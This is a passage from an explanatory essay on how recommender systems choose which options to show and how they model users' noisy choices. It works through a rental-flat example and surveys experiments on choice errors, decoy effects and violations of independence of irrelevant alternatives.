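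Noise also limits how many options are worth showing. Without noise, adding an option never lowers the EUS. With logit noise, the EUS of the sets from greedy search peaked at eight rental flats and then slowly declined, while the other methods stopped improving at around 10 to 12. Each extra flat gives the student another chance to pick the wrong one, and after the first few it improves little on the flats already shown. Picking errors alone cause this limit, without any fatigue from reading long lists.

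In a test with sets of three and no noise, showing the individually best flats did worse than query iteration in the early rounds but later caught up. As the belief about the person's utility function narrows, the few flats with the highest expected utility are increasingly the only ones that could still be the person's favourite.

### Catalogues with a million options

Greedy search and query iteration both examine every option in the catalogue, which is slow when there are a million. Vendrov and colleagues' gradient method avoids most of this work by adjusting the attributes of hypothetical items. Because of the equivalence theorem, the simplest version of this method can use one set as both the set it shows and the set of later recommendations, which halves the number of items to adjust.

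The theorem also suggests how to replace the hypothetical items with real ones. Vendrov and colleagues use one round of query iteration, in which they find the best real recommendation after each possible answer and show those items. The real items nearest to the hypothetical ones may differ only in some attribute that reveals nothing useful.

For sets of five from a million books, greedy search took 17.6 seconds to choose a question, while two versions of the gradient method took 3.1 and 1.0 seconds. On a catalogue of 1,682 films, greedy search was faster, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 2.7 and 0.95. The gradient method also found slightly worse first questions for the books, with a value of information of about 0.076 compared with 0.089 for the other methods. The gradient method is therefore worth using only when the catalogue is too large for the simpler methods.

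Some catalogues are too large to list. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, consider problems such as choosing a collection of projects within a budget, with about 2⁹⁹ possible collections. Their program chooses what to show using expected regret rather than the value of information. It finds the option whose largest expected regret against any rival is smallest, then asks the person to compare it with the rival that produces that largest regret. Standard optimisation software can find both options without listing the alternatives.

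A recommender can also choose its questions by their value of information and its recommendations by another method. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, built a simulated film recommender to generate 100,000 practice conversations. It chooses questions with the gradient method, assuming logit choices. When no question seems valuable enough, it draws one set of weights from its belief and recommends the k films that score highest for those weights. All k films then suit the same possible person, so the set gives little protection if the draw is wrong. The equivalence theorem suggests that the recommender could show a more varied set that would work as both a recommendation and a question.

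### Only one question ahead

EPU assumes that the system will ask one question and then make its final recommendation, so Boutilier's warning about looking only one step ahead applies to it. At γ = 1, five of the ten pairs of flats have a value of information of zero, because no single pick would change the recommendation from x2. One of these pairs is x2 and x4. If the student picked x4 from that pair several times, the website should eventually recommend it, but a program that looks only one step ahead gives the first question a value of zero.

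Vendrov and colleagues found evidence that this matters over a series of questions. On the film data, they searched every pair for the one with the highest value of information, which took more than a day of computing. The search reduced regret fastest over the first two questions but then lost its lead, and it needed six questions to cut regret to about a tenth of its starting value. A much simpler method, which drew two sets of weights at random from the belief and showed the film that scored highest under each, needed only five.

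The random draws may have helped because they keep testing possibilities that a one-step calculation would rule out. The same effect might explain why query iteration, which also started from random draws, did better than greedy search on the noisy Boston data.

Planning several questions ahead could also make the best set to recommend differ from the best set to ask about, even for people who never err. The equivalence theorem compares a set's value now with the value of one recommendation after one pick. If the student will answer five questions, the best first set may be one that prepares for the other four, and the theorem does not show that this set is also the best recommendation for a student who leaves after the first question.

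## Do people err less when the options differ more?

Under the logit model, people err less as the utility gap between the options grows, while under constant noise their error rate stays the same. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas for decades, mostly by asking people to choose between two gambles. Gambles are convenient because the experimenter can set the payoffs and probabilities exactly, then pay out on the chosen gamble.

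### Asking the same question twice

A person who follows the noiseless model always gives the same answer to the same pair, unless the two options are exactly tied, but real people often change their answers. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people reverse about 15–25% of their risky choices when asked again. In some experiments the repeat came days later, when a person's circumstances might have changed. But *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2007) lists several in which people still switched often, even though only minutes had passed and nothing relevant had happened in between.

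The error rate is lower than the reversal rate because a mistake on either occasion is enough to cause a reversal. Under constant noise, a person reverses a choice between two options with probability 2β(1 − β). Reversal rates of 15% and 25% imply error rates of about 8% and 15%, so β = 0.1 in the flat examples is realistic.

An average reversal rate cannot tell us which noisy model is right, since either can match it. The models differ in how reversals vary with the utility gap. If a website shows x1 and x4 to a student twice, the probability of two different answers is:

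| Student's w | Utility gap | Constant noise, β = 0.1 | Logit, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.015 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.251 | 18% | 14% |
| 1.00 | 0.650 | 18% | 0.3% |

One test is to sort pairs of options by utility gap and check whether reversals become less frequent as the gap grows. Nobody can observe the gap, so the researcher has to estimate it from the person's choices, using an assumed form for the utility function. The conclusion about the noise can depend on that assumption.

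### Eighty people and two kinds of error

Carbone and Hey (1999) faced this problem in *Which Error Story is Best?*. They used data from an experiment by Hey and Orme in which 80 people answered 100 questions, each a choice between two gambles. Several days later, they answered the same questions in a new order, with left and right swapped. After each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the person's chosen gamble for real money.

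One of their two error models was constant noise. The other added normally distributed noise to the utility gap, which gives the probit model, which is similar to the logit. They combined each error model with nine theories of how people value gambles and fitted every combination to each person separately.

Assuming that people maximise expected utility, the gap-based model fitted 46 of the 80 people better over both sessions, and constant noise fitted the other 34 better. Under one theory in which people also distort probabilities, constant noise fitted 48 people better and the gap-based model fitted 32 better. After a penalty for extra parameters, this second theory with constant noise ranked first for 25 people, more than any of the other 17 combinations of theory and noise model.

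Carbone and Hey also asked whether one error model consistently ranked above the other for the same person, whatever the theory of value. The gap-based model did so for 32 people and the constant-noise model for 21, while chance alone would produce about four such people in total. They conclude that no single error model is right for everybody. This conclusion is less certain than the test implies, because all nine comparisons for a person use the same 200 answers. Their search method also could not guarantee the best constant-noise fit, so they may have undercounted the people whom that model suits. Even so, the split is large enough that a website that assumes one response model for all its users will probably be wrong about many of them.

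The result can depend on the assumed theory of value for recommenders too. Suppose a student cares a lot about balconies and the website's utility function has no term for them. The student will sometimes turn down a flat that the function rates far higher, and the program will count this as a mistake even though the gap in utility is large. A comparison of response models would then tend to favour constant noise, even if the student had never clicked carelessly.

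There is also a psychological argument for a fixed error rate. In Shugan's "cost of thinking" theory of 1980, which Carbone and Hey discuss, people keep comparing two options until the chance of a mistake falls below an acceptable level. Near-ties would then take longer without necessarily producing more errors. Carbone and Hey object that a person would need to know how much the options differ to work out how many comparisons to make, and would then already know which was better. This objection seems too strong, since people can keep comparing until they feel sure. A more practical objection is that people scrolling through flats may not compare them that carefully.

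### Near-ties that almost nobody gets wrong

Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, also had people answer each question twice. The fixed error rate, as Harless and Camerer had used it, generally performed poorly. Adding noise to the utility gap instead predicted more violations of dominance than people committed.

One gamble dominates another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. For example, a 26% chance of £40 dominates a 25% chance of £40. The utility gap between them is tiny, so the logit model predicts that people will choose almost at random, even though the better gamble is obvious.

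The same thing can happen with flats. Suppose the list had a sixth flat, x6, exactly as close to the campus as x1 and very slightly larger (0.37 instead of 0.35). For a student with w = 0.55, the utility gap between the two is 0.011. With γ = 10, the logit model predicts that the student will pick the smaller flat 47% of the time. Constant noise predicts 10%, which is more realistic but still seems high for an attentive student. A higher γ would reduce the logit model's error on this pair, but it would also make the predicted choices implausibly consistent on every pair with a large gap.

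### Weights that vary from one choice to the next

A defender of the noiseless model could say that people who reverse a choice have not made a mistake. Perhaps the student was tired of their cramped room on Monday and cared more about space, then missed a lecture on Tuesday and cared more about distance. In the random preference model, which captures this idea, a person has a distribution of weights instead of a single w. For each choice, they draw a new w from the distribution and pick the best option for that w without error.

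The logit model adds separate noise to the utility of each flat, whereas the random preference model adds noise to the weights, w. A single draw of w determines the utilities of all the flats, so the utilities of two similar flats rise and fall together and their order rarely changes.

Suppose that a student's w varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.7, with an average of 0.55. They pick x4 over x1 whenever the day's w is above 0.511, which happens 63% of the time. The table compares this student with one who has a fixed w of 0.55 and logit noise:

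| Pair | Better flat at w = 0.55 | Utility gap | Picks it under logit, γ = 10 | Picks it under random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x4 | x4 | 0.052 | 63% | 63% |
| x2, x4 | x2 | 0.035 | 59% | 89% |
| x1, x6 | x6 | 0.011 | 53% | 100% |

The two models agree on the first pair. On the others the utility gap is smaller, so the logit student becomes less consistent, while the random preference student becomes more consistent. Under random preference, consistency depends on how much of the student's range of w lies on each side of the crossing point. For x2 and x4 that point is 0.667, near the top of the range. The utilities of x1 and x6 never cross as long as the student cares about size at all.

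For any one pair, random preference still implies that people err less as the gap grows. If the student's whole range of w shifts upwards, they pick x4 over x1 more often. But when we compare different pairs, a larger gap doesn't reliably mean fewer errors.

Random preference predicts no violations of dominance, but Loomes and Sugden found that people commit a few. Adding a small tremble to the model can account for them. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared combinations of random preference, noise on the utility gap and constant error, using two samples of 46 people who each made 90 paired choices. The best-fitting model combined random preference with a tremble, and trembles became less frequent as people gained experience. This makes sense if trembles are slips and misunderstandings, which practice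 should reduce.

A recommender that used random preference would also need the tremble. If the program used the fact that the student's w stays within 0.15 of its average, one click on x4 would rule out every average below 0.361, and an accidental click could again rule out the true average permanently.

Under this model, the website should estimate the student's average weights. With linear utility, the flat that is best under those weights is also best on average across the student's changing moods, which is a sensible target for somewhere they will live for a year. The model does not cover a student whose average weights change as they learn more about renting.

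### When a cautious person looks less cautious

The logit model has a further problem when the unknown parameter changes the shape of the utility function. Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk by a number ρ, with the utility of a sum of money z given by

u(z) = z^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ), or ln z if ρ = 1

At ρ = 0 the person is indifferent to risk, and higher values mean more caution. Wilcox considers a choice between £100 for certain and a gamble with even chances of £50 and £150. The more cautious a person is, the more firmly they should prefer the certain £100. The table shows what the logit model predicts for different values of ρ:

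| ρ | Certain sum as good as the gamble | Utility gap | Picks £100, plain logit, γ = 1 | Picks £100, gap divided by range, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | £97 | 1.057 | 74% | 57% |
| 0.5 | £93 | 0.681 | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | £87 | 0.144 | 54% | 79% |
| 2 | £75 | 0.003 | 50% | 92% |

Someone with ρ = 2 would accept £75 to avoid the gamble, yet the plain logit model predicts that they will choose almost at random between the gamble and a certain £100. A high ρ makes the utility curve nearly flat at these sums, so the utility gaps are small and, with γ fixed, the noise outweighs the preference. If somebody picked the £100 in 66% of trials, a program could not determine from that rate whether their ρ was about 0.5 or about 0.07.

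Rescaling the utility function can fix the problem for this pair, but Wilcox shows that under any fixed rescaling of this kind, the problem returns once the payoffs are large enough. He instead proposes dividing the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst payoffs in the pair, a rule he calls contextual utility. The last column of the table uses this rule, and the choices there become steadily safer as ρ rises. The idea comes from research on perception, in which people confuse two musical tones more often when the experiment covers a wider range of tones.

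Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree with much of this criticism but think it demands too much. For example, a moderately cautious person dislikes extra risk added only to a gamble's best payoffs, but an extremely cautious person hardly minds it, because they look at almost nothing except the worst payoff, which hasn't changed. A good model should therefore predict that the most cautious people are close to indifferent between the original gamble and the riskier one. However, Keffert and Schweizer accept that choices between a certain sum and a gamble should become safer as caution rises, so their argument does not justify the plain logit model in the table.

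The problem doesn't arise with the five flats because the utility gap between any two of them is linear in w. The more a student cares about size, the more strongly they prefer x4 to x1. But the problem could arise if a designer replaced the linear function with one whose curvature is unknown, for example to allow for the falling value of extra space.

### Predicting new choices

A flexible model can fit old choices well and still predict new ones badly, so tests on unseen choices are more useful to a recommender than tests of fit. Wilcox ran such a test on the Hey and Orme data. He estimated each model from choices between gambles with payoffs of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then predicted choices between gambles with payoffs of £10, £20 and £30. People had picked the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two groups but only 38% in the third, so the models had to predict a large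 shift in behaviour.

Contextual utility predicted best, ahead of plain logit noise, random preference and a version of the logit that uses the logarithm of utility. All four models included a small tremble. Apart from the logarithmic version, which did badly, the choice of noise model mattered more than the choice between expected utility and a theory with distorted probabilities. The choice of theory had seemed more important when the same models were fitted to all the choices at once.

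In *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) had 84 students each make 20 choices between gambles. For each student, they estimated the models from the other students' choices and then predicted that student's choices. Dividing the gap in utility between the gambles by the range of utilities again improved the predictions.

The improvements are real but small. In the second experiment, the probability that the logit model with expected utility gave to a typical actual choice rose from 64.1% to 64.8%. In Wilcox's test, the largest gain from replacing plain logit noise with contextual utility was about 3% in relative terms, enough to raise a probability of 60% to about 62%.

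Neither experiment tested constant noise on its own, so the best evidence on prediction does not settle the original dispute. It does suggest that the raw utility gap is the wrong measure of how easy a choice is. Everyone in the second experiment faced the same list of gambles, so it tested the models' predictions for new people but not for new options.

### Hard comparisons

Gajos and Weld's warning about very different designs raises the possibility that errors depend on how hard two options are to compare as well as on the utility gap. In *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) designed an experiment to test whether the noise comes from the individual options or from comparing them.

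In one experiment, 138 students each considered two bets. The long shot was a 25% chance of £40. The safer bet was a 90% chance of £10 for some students and a 65% chance of £10 for others. Each student compared both bets with guaranteed sums from £4 to £10 and with gambles that offered a 10% to 25% chance of £60. Every comparison came up at least three times.

As the alternative improves, fewer students stick with the original bet. The number falls sharply around the point of indifference if their valuation of the bet is precise, and gradually if it is noisy. If each bet has its own fixed amount of noise, the bet that looks noisier against the certain sums should also look noisier against the chances of £60.

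Butler and colleagues found the opposite. People seemed more consistent when the two options were of a similar kind. Their choices looked noisier when the long shot was set against the certain sums, and when the safer bet was set against the chances of £60. The logit model cannot produce this pattern, because it gives every option the same noise in every comparison. Random preference can, because changes in a person's attitude to risk matter most when one option is much riskier than the other. Butler and colleagues calculated that contextual utility, the winner in Wilcox's test, cannot produce it.

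Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns that evidence of hard comparisons can be misleading when it is pooled across people. In one snack experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and only the utility gap mattered, the last figure should have been at least 84%, because KitKat and Fruit Snacks would be the furthest apart in utility. The lower figure could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the same percentages could also come from people who never err, if 39% of them like Fruit Snacks best and the rest like KitKat best.

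Si developed a test that separates the two explanations and applied it to the snack data and to judgments of how similar images look. In both cases, differences between people explained the results better than difficulty did. Some patterns would have favored difficulty instead. For example, if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, no mixture of people whose errors depend only on utility gaps can explain the results.

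These results show that researchers can mistake a mixture of tastes for difficulty, not that every comparison is equally hard. A designer who estimates noise from the pooled clicks of many users can make the same mistake. If two students disagree about x1 and x4, we can't infer from that how often either of them errs. Differences between students could also partly explain the pattern in the experiment by Butler and colleagues, although the repeated questions let researchers look for that pattern within each person.

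### The logit model with a lapse rate

Many designers do not choose between constant noise and the logit model but combine them. With probability 1 − λ the person follows the logit model, and with probability λ their attention lapses and they pick at random:

P(x | w, S) = (1 − λ) × exp(γ·u(x; w)) / Σ exp(γ·u(y; w)) + λ/k

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary logit model. If γ is very large, it becomes constant noise with a tremble rate of λ. Between these extremes, people err often on near-ties and less often as the gap grows, but their error rate never falls below a minimum set by λ. With two flats, γ = 10 and λ = 0.1, a student who cares only about size wrongly picks x1 over x4 about 5% of the time, compared with 0.15% under the ordinary logit.

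The lapse rate matters most after an accidental click. If the student with w = 0 taps x4 by accident, the tap multiplies the odds of w = 1 against w = 0 by about 900 when the model has no lapse rate, and by 19 when the lapse rate is 10%. Adding a lapse rate hardly changes what the program learns from near-ties.

Wilcox used a lapse rate of this kind, partly because noise on the utility gap poorly predicts how rarely people violate dominance. He treated choices with a dominated option as a special case, in which people err only when they lapse. When Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's comparisons of short video clips in 2017, they similarly assumed that 10% of answers were random.

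The mixture is harder to fit than the plain logit because its log-likelihood is no longer concave. Lapses are also too rare to measure well in one person. Wilcox found that most individual estimates were exactly zero. In a larger experiment, with 500 choices per person, he found no evidence that the rate varied between people, so he assumed a common rate for everyone. A website could do the same by estimating λ from many users and keeping it fixed while it learns each student's w. The mixture with a shared λ seems a better default than either pure model, although it still doesn't account for difficult comparisons or changing weights.

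### How to test the models on recommended sets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pairs of gambles, and it may not carry over to flats. Gambles require people to think about probabilities, which many find hard. A student looking at flats sees photographs and addresses, can remember what they picked last time, and often has more than two options on the page.

A better experiment would show the same students sets of flats over several days, repeating some sets. It would vary the utility gap separately from the similarity of the flats. For example, two pairs could have the same estimated gap, with the flats in one pair differing only in rent and those in the other differing in every respect. A few sets should also include a flat that is worse than another in one respect and better in none. If students almost never pick that flat, even when the difference is small, that would be evidence against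 the plain logit model, which predicts frequent errors when the utility gap is small.

The experimenter could avoid estimating the gap by asking students to choose for a client with stated priorities. Si describes a similar method for gambles, in which researchers ask which one has the higher expected payoff, so they know the correct answer. But choosing for a client removes any uncertainty students have about their own tastes, and that uncertainty may be an important source of noise in real searches.

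Sets of three would make it much easier to see how the constant-noise and logit models differ in the mistakes they predict. Suppose a student with w = 0.8 looks at x1, x2 and x4, with utilities of 0.416, 0.760 and 0.800. Under constant noise, the student is equally likely to pick x1 or x2 by mistake. The logit model with γ = 10 predicts that the student will mistakenly pick x2 about 31 times as often as x1. The experimenter could check whether mistakes favour the runner-up knowing only how the student ranks the three flats, provided that adding a third flat does not change how the student compares the other two.

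## Does the rest of the set change the choice between two options?

Suppose a student who sees only x1 and x4 picks x4 twice as often as x1. The website then adds x2 to the page. The student now picks x2 some of the time, but on the other occasions they may still pick x4 twice as often as x1. If so, their choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the axiom from which Luce derived the logit formula. It requires that, for any set S containing x and y,

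P(x | w, S) / P(y | w, S) = P(x | w, {x, y}) / P(y | w, {x, y})

The logit model always obeys this rule, because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the odds. The odds therefore depend only on γ and the utility gap between x and y. The noiseless model obeys the rule whenever the odds are defined. If a third option has higher utility than both x and y, the person never picks either, so the odds are undefined.

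Under the constant-noise model, the rest of the set can change the odds between two options. For a student with w = 0.55, x2 is worth 0.585, x4 0.550 and x1 0.499. With β = 0.1, the odds of the student picking x4 over x1 are 9 to 1 when the page shows only those two. When x2 is added, x4 is no longer the best flat, so its probability falls from α to β, and the student picks x4 and x1 equally often. Under the logit model with γ = 10, the odds of picking x4 over x1 are about 1.7 to 1 with or without x2.

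All three models obey a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option never makes a person more likely to pick any of the others.

### A near-copy of one option

Suppose a student is indifferent between flats A and B and picks each half the time. The landlord of B then lists the flat upstairs, which is almost identical. A student who sees this as a choice between two buildings will still pick A half the time, and each of the B flats a quarter of the time. But the logit model predicts a third for each flat, because the odds between A and B have to stay at 1 to 1. The model adds independent noise to each flat's utility, although anything that draws the student to one B flat would probably draw them to the other.

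A program that learns with the logit model will wrongly infer that A is better than B by ln 2/γ, or about 0.069 at γ = 10, because this student picks A twice as often as B. If A is x4 and B is x1, the most likely w is 0.563 instead of 0.511, and further picks from the same set only narrow the belief around the wrong value. The mistake is harmless here, because x2 is the best of the five flats at either value. With γ = 5 and three near-identical flats instead of two, the most likely w would be 0.676, and the program would rank x4 best.

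The risk is greater if the website fills the page with the individually best flats, because near-copies have nearly the same expected utility and so tend to appear together. A set chosen to maximise the expected utility of selection (EUS) under the noiseless model rarely contains near-copies.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a remedy for robots that learn from people's movements, where almost every movement has near-copies. They divide each option's logit weight by its total similarity to everything in the set:

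P(x | w, S) ∝ exp(γ·u(x; w)) / Σ s(x, y), where the sum runs over every y in S, including x

The similarity s(x, y) is highest for options with identical attributes and falls towards zero as they differ more. If identical options have a similarity of 1, the rule divides A's weight by 1 and each B flat's weight by 2, which brings A's choice probability back to a half.

In a test of the similarity rule, 80 people recruited online chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw two equally short routes, left and right, and 47.5% went left. The second group saw the same routes plus two more on the right. The logit model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and the similarity rule predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%. Only 37 people's choices counted in that group, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 points. This result is enough to reject the logit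 prediction, but not to show that people ignore near-copies completely.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. The program could compare each movement with only a random sample of possible alternatives, so they checked how much the results varied between samples. In one task, keeping the mug away from a laptop, the similarity rule gave steadier results from a single person's movement when the samples were small, but less steady results when they pooled all 12 people's movements. The rule also requires the designer to know which attributes people use to judge similarity.

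### Decoys and compromises

A near-copy takes most of its share from the option it resembles, which psychologists call the similarity effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that a similar but slightly worse option can instead increase the share of the option it resembles. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer might cost $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and another $2.60 with a rating of 70. For some students they added a decoy, such as a $1.80 beer with a rating of 40. Only the first beer dominates this decoy, because the second costs more.

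Only 2% of choices went to the decoys, but adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points on average. This attraction effect violates regularity, so none of the three response models can produce it. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the within-person difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

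The similarity rule makes the prediction worse here. Suppose the student is indifferent between A and B, and the website adds a decoy that is 0.1 worse than B but counts as fully similar to it. At γ = 10, the rule predicts that A's share will rise from 50% to 59%, whereas the attraction effect would raise B's share.

People can also choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the set. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gave 372 students sets of products that traded one attribute against another, and changed which option was the middle one, or compromise. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. For example, 26% of students picked a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair when it was at one end of the range, and 48% picked it when it was in the middle.

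In his clearest case, students chose between a flat 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition, and half of them picked the nearer one. Other students also saw a third flat, 1 mile away and in worse condition, that was unavailable. Of these students, 66% picked the flat 6 miles away. The third flat could not draw choices away from either of the others, yet the odds of picking the 6-mile flat over the 11-mile one rose from 1 to 1 to almost 2 to 1.

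Simonson suggests that people who are unsure what they want look for reasons to choose an option, and that "it clearly beats that one" and "it's a sensible compromise" are both easy to find. In line with this, the attraction effect was stronger among students who expected to justify their choices to the class. But the compromise effect was hardly any stronger.

He also measured both effects by adding terms to a logit model that already included each student's stated priorities. Being the compromise added 0.63 to the logarithm of an option's odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Dominating another option added 1.17, which multiplies them by about 3.2. A program that assumes γ = 10 and omits these terms would treat the effects as utility differences of 0.063 and 0.117.

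### The dispute over the attraction effect

By 2014 the attraction effect was a staple of marketing courses. That year Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies and argued that the effect largely depends on describing every attribute with a number:

| How people learned about the options | Studies | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
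| Numbers, with a picture or verbal description as well | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or otherwise conveyed without a number | 27 | 0 |

(The table leaves out one study, which does not appear in their breakdown.)

In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy offering a 28% chance of $30. When the experimenters printed the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they showed the same probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

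They also tried flats, each shown with a photograph of the view and a number for the floor area. The decoy was a slightly smaller flat with a dirty window. It raised the share of the flat it resembled from 43% to 48%, which was not significant. With 256 people, this study alone could easily have missed a real effect of 9 points. But 27 studies are unlikely to all miss an effect of that size, and in many of them the decoy lowered the share of the option it resembled. Similarly, Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, they found it no more often than expected by chance.

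Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that the effect disappears when something else about the options matters more, or when people do not notice that one option dominates another. He maintained that well-designed studies often find it, especially where price is an attribute. His point about noticing is persuasive and may explain why numbers matter. But price alone does not seem to be enough, since Frederick and colleagues included prices in their studies of hotel rooms and drinks and found no effect in either.

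More recent evidence shows that the effect does not require attribute values to be shown as numbers. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their design and analysis in advance and tested 2,293 people with six products. They found the effect in 23 of 24 combinations of format, layout and order, including most of those with bar charts, though it was weaker with bar charts than with numbers. On average, people picked the dominating option about 1.5 times as often as its competitor. For three products with newly chosen attribute values, the effect was significant in only 11 of the 24 combinations, but each test had half as much data.

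Bar charts still show every attribute on a readable scale, so this result does not contradict the studies with photographs. People who compare flats on a website will probably show some attraction effect if it lists rents and distances in a table, and little or none if it shows mainly photographs. Decoys are also easy to avoid, because an option dominated by another in the set adds nothing to the EUS of a noiseless chooser.

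Compromise options are harder to avoid, because a good set of three usually spreads its options along a trade-off, which puts one of them in the middle. In the set x1, x2 and x4, for example, x2 is in the middle for both size and closeness.

### Order, length and unfamiliar options

Someone who looks at two options side by side probably considers both. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzes votes on Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see anonymous answers from two AI models, and say which is better. Appearing on the right raised an answer's log-odds of being chosen by only 0.02, enough to raise a 50% chance to 50.5%.

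Order can still matter in a set of three. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the attraction effect was strongest when the decoy came first, followed by the option that dominated it, and weakest when the competitor stood between them. This may be because people compare neighbouring options more readily.

A long list raises a different problem, because people may never reach the bottom. A cascade model assumes that the person reads from the top, decides about each option in turn, and stops at the first one they like. If aⱼ is the probability that they accept the option in position j once they see it, then

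P(pick position j) = aⱼ × (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aⱼ₋₁)

Under the cascade model, a student who would accept either of two flats half the time picks the first 50% of the time and the second only 25%. A logit program with γ = 10 would infer the same false gap in utility, 0.069, as in the example of the flat upstairs. In the cascade model, a click gives no information about the options below it. The model needs few extra parameters, but the website has to shuffle the order. If it always puts its best guess first, the data cannot separate a flat's appeal from the effect of its position.

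The best list length depends partly on effort. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, assume that the effort of searching a set grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from 8 options to 16 adds no more effort than going from 2 to 4. The user can also spend effort describing what they want, and a larger set makes up for whatever they leave out. In an example with 15 features and plausible values for effort, the best set has 15 items. This result relies on an assumed measure of effort, without data from people, and assumes that the user finds the best item in the set. Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations left out search effort but allowed for mistakes, and the benefit of extra flats peaked at eight. People who both tire and make mistakes may be best served by a shorter list than either calculation suggests.

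If Simonson is right that people fall back on easy reasons when they are unsure of their preferences, set effects should be largest for options that are too unfamiliar to judge. He cites an experiment in which explaining the attribute values in more detail weakened the attraction effect but did not remove it.

A website can also let people decline to choose. On Arena, 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both bad". Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each answer and treat "both bad" as a third option with its own utility. If these people had been forced to pick an answer, many would have chosen almost at random.

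### Set effects that look like preferences

Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out over many picks, but set effects do not, because the system chooses the sets and may keep putting the same option in a favourable position.

Suppose the website keeps showing x1, x2 and x4 to a student with w = 0.70, who likes x4 slightly better than x2 (utility 0.70 against 0.69). At γ = 10, without any set effect, they would pick x4 a little more often than x2. If being in the middle multiplies the odds of x2 by 1.9, they pick x2 61% of the time, x4 36% and x1 3%. A plain logit program fitted to many such picks would estimate w ≈ 0.665, just below the point where x2 and x4 are equally good, and would recommend x2. If it then shows x2 between x1 and x4 again, the new picks will appear to confirm the estimate.

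The student loses only 0.01 here. The estimate moves so little because they almost never pick x1, which is strong evidence that they care about size. The effect could cause a larger loss if every option in the set had a real chance of being chosen. Showing x2 and x4 as a pair would help correct the error, since neither is then a compromise.

### Models that relax the rule

**Nested logit** puts similar options into groups whose members share part of their noise. A group of m equally good options then acts like one option with utility

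u + (μ/γ)·ln m

The parameter μ runs from 0, where near-copies count as one option, to 1, where the model is the ordinary logit. The 41% who went left in the route experiment would fit a μ of about 0.24. The model has one extra parameter for each group, or one in total if all groups share the same μ. Estimating μ requires sets with different numbers of similar options, and the designer has to define the groups beforehand. IIA still holds within each group.

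**Mixed logit** averages the logit formula over a distribution of weights:

P(x | S) = ∫ P(x | w, S) f(w) dw

Two nearly identical options do well or badly under the same weights, so they compete mainly with each other. Modelling this can take a lot of data. Fradkin and colleagues fitted a model with 200 parameters, 105 of them separate effects for the AI models, to 115,396 votes. In their tests on simulated data, estimates of small differences in taste could still be biased or come out near zero.

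In their model the weights vary between people, but each person still follows the ordinary logit and so satisfies IIA. A Bayesian recommender similarly averages over its probability distribution for w when it predicts a pick, so its predictions can violate IIA even though its response model does not. One person's choices could violate IIA in this way only if their weights varied from one choice to the next, as in the random preference model.

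Nested logit and mixed logit both still obey regularity, so neither can reproduce the attraction effect. The direct solution is to add terms for dominance and compromise, as Simonson did. Two terms are easy to estimate from many users' choices, provided that the same options appear in different sets. If a flat is always the middle option, the program cannot determine how much of its popularity comes from its position.

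### A test with a flat that is already let

Large effects in experiments do not show that IIA fails badly enough to matter in sets of two to five flats. Pooled clicks can also be misleading when people's tastes differ, as in the snack experiment. Asking the same people twice avoids this problem but encourages them to repeat their earlier answers.

Simonson's unavailable flat suggests a better test. The website could show every student the same two flats and show a random half of them a third, marked "already let". No student can pick the third flat, so if students have stable tastes and obey IIA, the split between the other two should be the same in both groups, however much tastes differ. The third flat could be a near-copy of one of the two for some students, and a decoy or a more extreme option for others. The test would need about 150 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting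 a change from 50% to 66%, and about 480 for a change of 9 points.

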